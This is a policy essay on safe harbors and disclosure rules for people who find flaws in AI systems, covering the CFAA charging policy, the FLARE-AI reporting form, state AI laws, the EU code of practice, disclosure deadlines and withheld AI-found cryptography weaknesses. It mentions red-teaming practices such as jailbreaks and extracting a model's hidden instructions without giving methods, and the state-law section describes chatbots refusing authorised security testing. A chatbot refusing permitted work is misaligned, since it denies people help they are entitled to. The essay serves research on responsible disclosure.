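A company's promise does not bind prosecutors. In a letter of 16 April 2024, *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA*, HackerOne asked the Justice Department to consider a policy protecting independent, good-faith testing of AI. The department had already directed prosecutors in its 2022 policy not to charge people for good-faith security research, but it defined such research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability".

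In October 2024 HackerOne (2024) praised the department for supporting similar protection for people who identify safety and security problems in AI models, but the department did not change its charging policy. A year later, HackerOne (2025) told the White House's science and technology office that the policy still did not explicitly cover tests for toxic content, unintended outcomes and other harms unrelated to security. Cohen repeated the point in January 2026, telling Johnson that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

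A clarification would probably make little difference to a researcher who asks a chatbot about medicine through a valid account, because after *Van Buren* prosecutors would have a weak case even without the policy. A clarification would help more in doubtful situations, such as extracting a model's hidden instructions or returning under a new account after a ban. It would also give university lawyers official guidance to consult when a researcher asks whether a project is legally safe.

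### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form, puts part of the 2025 proposal into practice. Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 existing systems that AI companies, security agencies and incident databases run for reporting AI flaws and incidents.

| Feature | Systems with the feature, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Reporter may stay anonymous | 3 |
| Allows public disclosure | 9 |
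| Shares or coordinates reports across organisations | 8 |

The systems also collected very different information. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the form run by MITRE, a nonprofit that works on security for the US government, had 53. Most identified the model only by name, although a developer also needs to know the version and whether the person reporting the flaw used the website, the API or another company's product. There was little sign that AI companies passed reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw.

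Longpre and colleagues then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including nine who worked for AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted enough detail to act on. FLARE-AI therefore has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the fields relevant to each report.

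Suppose the researcher with the dosing results uses FLARE-AI. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The researcher answers no to all three, so the form omits its questions about attackers. The researcher then names the affected chatbots and describes the flaw. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the systems named. These may include the developers, coordination bodies and public incident databases.

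FLARE-AI lets the researcher choose who receives a report, then sends it through a direct connection or an official email address. If three companies' chatbots make the same mistake, one submission can reach all three companies. The researcher can also download the report without sending it. FLARE-AI does not require a name and by default keeps no copy on its servers.

FLARE-AI cannot give the researcher any legal protection. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves difficult questions about liability and safe harbors unresolved. Its anonymity is also limited, because a useful report includes the exact questions that produced the wrong doses, and a company might find the account that sent them by searching its logs.

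The legal risk is most serious for sexual images of children. A researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce them may commit a crime just by possessing the evidence or attaching it to a report. A company's safe harbor would not protect the researcher, because a company cannot authorise that crime. Only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on this. When a user reports such material, FLARE-AI stops the normal process and explains which authorities to contact.

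No one has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws, and its designers leave a comparison of reporting rates to future work. Security researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had found, which helped the designers correct confusing questions. Several recipients have committed to accepting reports through the system. FLARE-AI should help a good deal if people stay silent mainly because they can't find the right form, but it will do much less for those who stay silent because they broke the terms of service to find the flaw.

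### What the state laws leave out

In August 2026 disclose.io, the nonprofit that publishes template safe harbor wording, reviewed ten state measures on frontier AI. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reports that none creates a new offence for researchers. The measures require large AI developers to take steps such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents, but none contains a safe harbor for authorised, good-faith security research that uses an AI model.

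disclose.io was concerned with researchers who use AI as a tool to test other systems. Suppose a hospital hires someone to check whether an attacker could change the doses on its bedside monitors, and that person asks a chatbot to help interpret the results. The chatbot's developer may have a legal duty to plan for cyberattacks that use its model. The request looks much like an attacker's, so refusing it is the safer choice for the developer, even though the hospital has given permission.

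disclose.io accepts that an ordinary security test falls far below the laws' thresholds for a catastrophe, but it expects developers to restrict any capability that could in theory lead to one. It calls this effect an inference and notes that AI companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. So far, then, the measures have given developers another reason to refuse but have not been shown to block a particular project.

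The wording of the bills affects how strong that reason is. A Michigan bill lists among critical risks any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not distinguish an attacker from a tester with a signed contract. California's law covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. It therefore excludes most tests with a person in charge, but it may still cover an automated scanner working alone with the owner's consent.

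Connecticut's definition is the most helpful to researchers. It limits cyberattacks to access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system, or makes them unavailable. The test of the hospital's monitors is not a cyberattack in Connecticut because the hospital agreed to it. disclose.io recommends this definition to other legislatures but points out that it is not a safe harbor. The developer doesn't have to plan for authorized tests as a catastrophic risk, but may still treat them as misuse and close the tester's account.

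The definition would also do little for someone who tests the chatbot itself without an invitation, because the developer's authorisation is what matters and the developer has not given it.

### Europe's code and Congress

The European Union has come closest to combining the two safe harbors. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to give a sufficient number of independent outside evaluators free access to these models and to publish the criteria for choosing the evaluators.

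They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing a model or publishing the findings. In return, evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. The company may delay publication for no more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

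OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign. The signatories' commitment covers both lawsuits and suspended accounts, which HackerOne's statement does not clearly do. The commitment also limits how long signatories can keep an evaluator quiet.

However, the commitment protects evaluators whom a company has given access, and the company applies the selection criteria. A researcher who starts testing with an ordinary subscription may have no claim to it. The chapter also concerns "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, so a wrong dose of fever medicine is very unlikely to qualify. Because the commitment is part of a code that companies sign for regulators, an evaluator who lost an account would probably have to complain to the EU's AI Office instead of suing.

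Federal proposals in the United States have focused more on employees and record-keeping than on outside testers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect workers who report dangers, but not researchers who have never worked for the company. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced in 2024, would have extended the government's vulnerability databases to AI and created a public database of AI incidents. It lapsed when that Congress ended. The bill mainly covered the handling of filed reports, so it would have done little for people who were afraid to report a flaw.

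### How the protections compare

The 2024 proposal would best protect the researcher with five hundred wrong answers about fever medicine, but no major developer had fully adopted it when Stanford HAI published its brief in 2025. Of the options a company can adopt today, HackerOne's statement fits the study well but leaves the researcher's account at risk. The EU code protects accounts, but it probably wouldn't cover this flaw or this researcher.

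| Measure | Whom it protects | Whose actions it limits | Which flaws it covers | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and technical safe harbors, proposed 2024 | Good-faith researchers | The AI company, in court and over accounts | Security, safety and trustworthiness flaws | Only if a company adopts them |
| Flaw disclosure programmes, proposed 2025 | Researchers who follow the rules of engagement | The AI company, in court | A broad range of flaws | Only if a company adopts them |
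| HackerOne's AI statement, January 2026 | Good-faith researchers who report to the company | The adopting company, in court | Flaws, vulnerabilities and unintended outcomes | On adopters, for systems they own or control |
| Anthropic's public bounty, May 2026 rules | Researchers whom Anthropic judges to be in good faith | Anthropic, in court | Security vulnerabilities; not jailbreaks or hallucinations | Anthropic may change the rules for future reports |
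| Justice Department policy, 2022 | Good-faith security researchers | Federal prosecutors | Security flaws; unclear for other AI flaws | The department may replace it |
| FLARE-AI, 2026 | Nobody in law; reporters can withhold their names | Nobody | All flaws, except child sexual abuse material | No |
| Connecticut's AI act, 2026 | No safe harbor; authorised security tests are not "cyberattacks" | Nobody who might act against a researcher | Catastrophic risks | Yes, on developers |
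| EU code of practice, 2025 | Outside evaluators to whom a company gives access | Signatories, in court and over accounts | Systemic risks | Companies choose whether to sign |

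## When is delaying or withholding a flaw report justified?

Even rules that protect researchers usually allow some delay before publication. The EU code of practice normally lets a company hold back an evaluator's findings for up to 30 business days. A delay is easiest to justify when publication would help attackers more than users and the company cannot keep extending it. This standard gives little reason to withhold reports of a chatbot that recommends wrong doses of medicine. The weaknesses in internet encryption that OpenAI and Anthropic were withholding in December 2026 are a much harder case.

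### The case for keeping quiet

If someone publishes wording that makes a chatbot give expert help with biological weapons, anyone can copy it without understanding why it works. Reports of conventional vulnerabilities are usually less dangerous. Google Project Zero (2019), which looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, explains that it typically publishes only one part of an attack, and that attackers need to do substantial further work before they can use it.

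The developer may also be unable to fix the flaw completely. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but a jailbreak may exploit something the model learned throughout its training, and blocking one wording may leave many others that work. In that case, publication gives attackers a method without helping the developer fix the flaw. The developer also cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

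When several companies' models share a weakness, the first company to fix its model and publish the flaw exposes the others. Project Zero faced a similar problem with Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several manufacturers, and kept them private for 216 days. But Project Zero has also found that telling more people in private can lead to leaks, slower repairs and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

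Anthropic faced the last of these problems in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. The partners had asked for confidentiality agreements, but Anthropic loosened them in May 2026 so that partners could share important findings more widely, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately pressed for this because the programme left out most financial supervisors.

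Finally, some evidence is dangerous or illegal in itself, such as working instructions for a weapon or sexual images of children. That is a good reason to leave the material out of a public report permanently, but not to hide the fact that a model produces it.

### Publication after a deadline

Without a time limit, companies could use these arguments to postpone publication forever. Security researchers therefore often set a deadline for coordinated disclosure and publish on that date even if the vendor has not fixed the vulnerability.

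Google's researchers adopted deadlines after letting vendors choose the date for more than a decade. Many vulnerabilities had taken over six months to fix, and some were never fixed. Attackers were also finding many of the same vulnerabilities on their own, so secrecy protected users less than vendors assumed.

Project Zero gives a vendor 90 days to fix a vulnerability before the team publishes the details. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. The team may allow 14 extra days if a fix is nearly ready. If the vendor refuses to fix the problem, the team publishes without waiting. By July 2025, the team had applied the deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities and had made exceptions in only ten cases. Vendors had fixed 95.5% of the vulnerabilities before publication.

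These are Google Project Zero's own figures, and vendors might have become faster anyway. The team also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that have no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other researchers reported. Still, the figures show that researchers who set a fixed deadline rarely have to publish a vulnerability before the vendor fixes it.

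The team has also begun a trial, which Willis (2025) announced, of telling the public within about a week that it has reported a vulnerability. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the vendor, the product and the deadline, but does not describe the fault. The early notice is meant to help companies that build the affected component into their own products, because users stay exposed until those companies also release the fix.

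Anthropic is shortening its deadlines for vulnerabilities that its models find in other people's software. It has allowed 90 days, but for reports made from 1 January 2027 it will aim to publish after 30 days if the vulnerability is of critical or high severity, and after 45 days otherwise. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also says that if whoever maintains the software does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers' AI tools will soon find the same vulnerabilities.

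| Policy | Usual limit on secrecy | If attackers already use the flaw | Publication after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, with up to 14 more if a fix is close | 7 days | Details after 30 days |
| Anthropic, for flaws its models find in others' software, from 2027 | 30 or 45 days, with a possible 14 more | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | Full technical details usually after 30 days |
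| Transluce, for security vulnerabilities in public AI systems | 60 days, unless both sides agree on longer | No separate limit | No separate limit |
| Anthropic's bug bounty, for flaws outsiders find in its systems | Until Anthropic gives written confirmation | No separate limit | No separate limit |

Anthropic is stricter with other developers than with itself. In one version of its bounty rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it gives written permission. The rules set no deadline for giving that permission. A researcher could reasonably ask Anthropic to accept the same 30- or 45-day deadline it gives other developers.

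### More reports than people can check

A deadline is fair only if someone has time to read the report. AI models now find possible vulnerabilities much faster than people can check them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% to be real. That share includes bugs that had already been reported or that maintainers were unlikely to fix, so the proportion of useful findings was lower.

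Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the reports, or about 12%. Some reports were too recent for a fix, but a maintainer who receives several serious reports at once may also struggle to meet a 30-day deadline for each. Anthropic says it tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports.

The outside firms had not checked 3,225 of the reports, in some cases because maintainers had asked for the unchecked findings. If these were wrong as often as the reviewed ones, about 185 would be false alarms. The true number could be quite different, because the reviewers prioritized the most serious findings. People who submit a chatbot's output unchecked probably have a much higher error rate than a company that pays six firms to review its findings.

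Some machine-written reports are also harder to check than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in his post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code. A subtler result may come with a computer-checked proof, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem. A chatbot's answers about doses vary, so to check a report about them, the company must repeat the questions many times and measure the error rate.

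This burden justifies asking for reproducible examples and limiting how many reports one person can send at a time, but not secrecy about a flaw the company has already confirmed.

### Which AI flaws need a private warning first?

Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, applies its 60-day limit only to security vulnerabilities. Under the August 2026 version of its policy, a flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users can do concrete harm with it in the near term, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Transluce generally tells the developer about such a vulnerability before telling the public, and may also warn other developers whose systems could share it.

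Most other problems with a model's behaviour, such as manipulation or bad responses to users in a mental health crisis, count as "behavioral flaws". Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of these. It considers whether the developer could and would fix the flaw during the delay, and whether secrecy would make the public safer. It may give no notice to a developer that offers researchers no safe harbor or has a record of retaliating against them.

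The chatbot that recommends triple the correct dose of fever medicine has a behavioural flaw under this policy, because an attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing about it. The company might be able to fix the flaw within days, perhaps by making the chatbot consult a verified dosing table. But parents are using the chatbot in the meantime, and a warning would prompt them to check the bottle. The researcher should therefore give the company at most a few days to point out mistakes in the study, then publish.

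The researcher has a reason to withhold some of the test questions. If all five hundred were public, the company could correct those answers and leave similar ones wrong. Transluce's policy lets Transluce withhold some examples so that it can later check whether a repair worked.

Transluce lists universal jailbreaks among security vulnerabilities, but a jailbreak with no specific fix would fail the third condition in Transluce's own definition of a vulnerability. If Transluce then treated it as a behavioural flaw, the lack of a fix would weaken the case for warning the developer first. That seems the wrong result for a jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons. An exception in the policy largely solves this by letting Transluce withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially when nobody can patch the system.

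A researcher could responsibly publish the names of the affected models, the kind of harm and how often the safeguards failed, without giving the wording that got past them. The researcher would send the full method to the developer privately, for example through the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. Readers would know that the safeguards were weaker than the company had claimed, but attackers would still have to find the method themselves.

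### The withheld cryptography findings

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard for attackers to solve. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. AI helped to find these flaws, but they are in other people's systems rather than in AI. They still raise the question of delay in an extreme form, because no single vendor can issue a patch, and organisations have to replace the affected encryption, which can take years.

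The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and did not name the affected algorithms. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and did not say when they would publish more. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it described new attacks on two other algorithms in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), but those attacks did not affect any system in use.

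Three days before the joint statement, officials had warned the public that the discoveries affected some encryption in current use but did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications and breaks foreign codes, told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. This encryption is designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies say it does not share the weaknesses.

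What officials asked of the companies in private is less clear. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly for fear that China would steal it, but could not establish whether all of them did. Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused, and that the NSA was considering rules that could require security clearances and give it a first look at findings (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). The rules might also limit commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses with AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The NSA has disputed the reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

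Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, accepts that discoveries should be disclosed carefully when they threaten systems in use and people need time to respond, but she opposes slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that encryption earns trust by surviving repeated attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's reputation.

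Her distinction is useful because defenders who know about a method can still prepare while the companies delay publishing it, but if the companies stop looking, an adversary may find the next weakness first. A limit on commercial users would go further, because it would stop outsiders from testing as well as publishing.

Secrecy also caused problems. The lack of detail left room for speculation that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed (Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*). Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that replacing encryption in a panic would cost more than a planned replacement and could bring down important systems. The secrecy was also incomplete,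 since an outside specialist tried to infer the affected algorithm from the NSA's advice about which algorithms to remove.

Withholding the methods seems justified while so many systems remain exposed. Whether to name the algorithms is harder to decide. Project Zero can safely announce that a product has a vulnerability because all complex software has some. But naming an encryption standard that experts have trusted for years would tell rival laboratories which algorithm to attack with their models. People who run hospitals and banks, however, need to know which systems to replace first, and the case for telling them will grow stronger as others come closer to finding the weaknesses independently.

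### How to tell a delay from suppression

A justified delay has a fixed end date. The joint statement on cryptography set none. Replacing the encryption would probably take more than 90 days, but the companies could still commit to one date for naming the algorithms and another for an outside panel to decide whether the methods should stay secret.

Anthropic makes such promises easier to check by publishing a hash for each vulnerability it finds in open-source software. A hash is a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the contents, but once the details come out, anyone can confirm that they match it. The company still has to choose to publish them, however. In June 2026 the security firm VulnCheck noted that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline and were still secret.

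The secrecy should also cover only what an attacker could use. The US rule on health records similarly lists the few things a vendor may restrict. A company has a good argument for hiding a jailbreak's wording, but that argument does not extend to the product's name or the number of times its safeguards failed.

The full report should go to someone outside the company who has no interest in burying it. The NSA has the expertise to judge the cryptography findings, but it could also use them to spy. Soghoian would prefer the government to speak through NIST, the agency that sets civilian encryption standards, and wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk. A ban on keeping reported vulnerabilities for government use, like the one CISA imposes on civilian agencies, would make it easier to trust the NSA to see the findings first.

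Finally, the company may ask for dangerous details to be removed but should have no say over the conclusions. METR kept control of its conclusions at Anthropic, although redactions removed much of its evidence. The chatbot's developer would be delaying the report if it asked the researcher to wait five days while it corrected the doses, but it would be trying to suppress the finding if it asked the researcher to call a triple dose a "minor inaccuracy", even if it let the report appear the same day.
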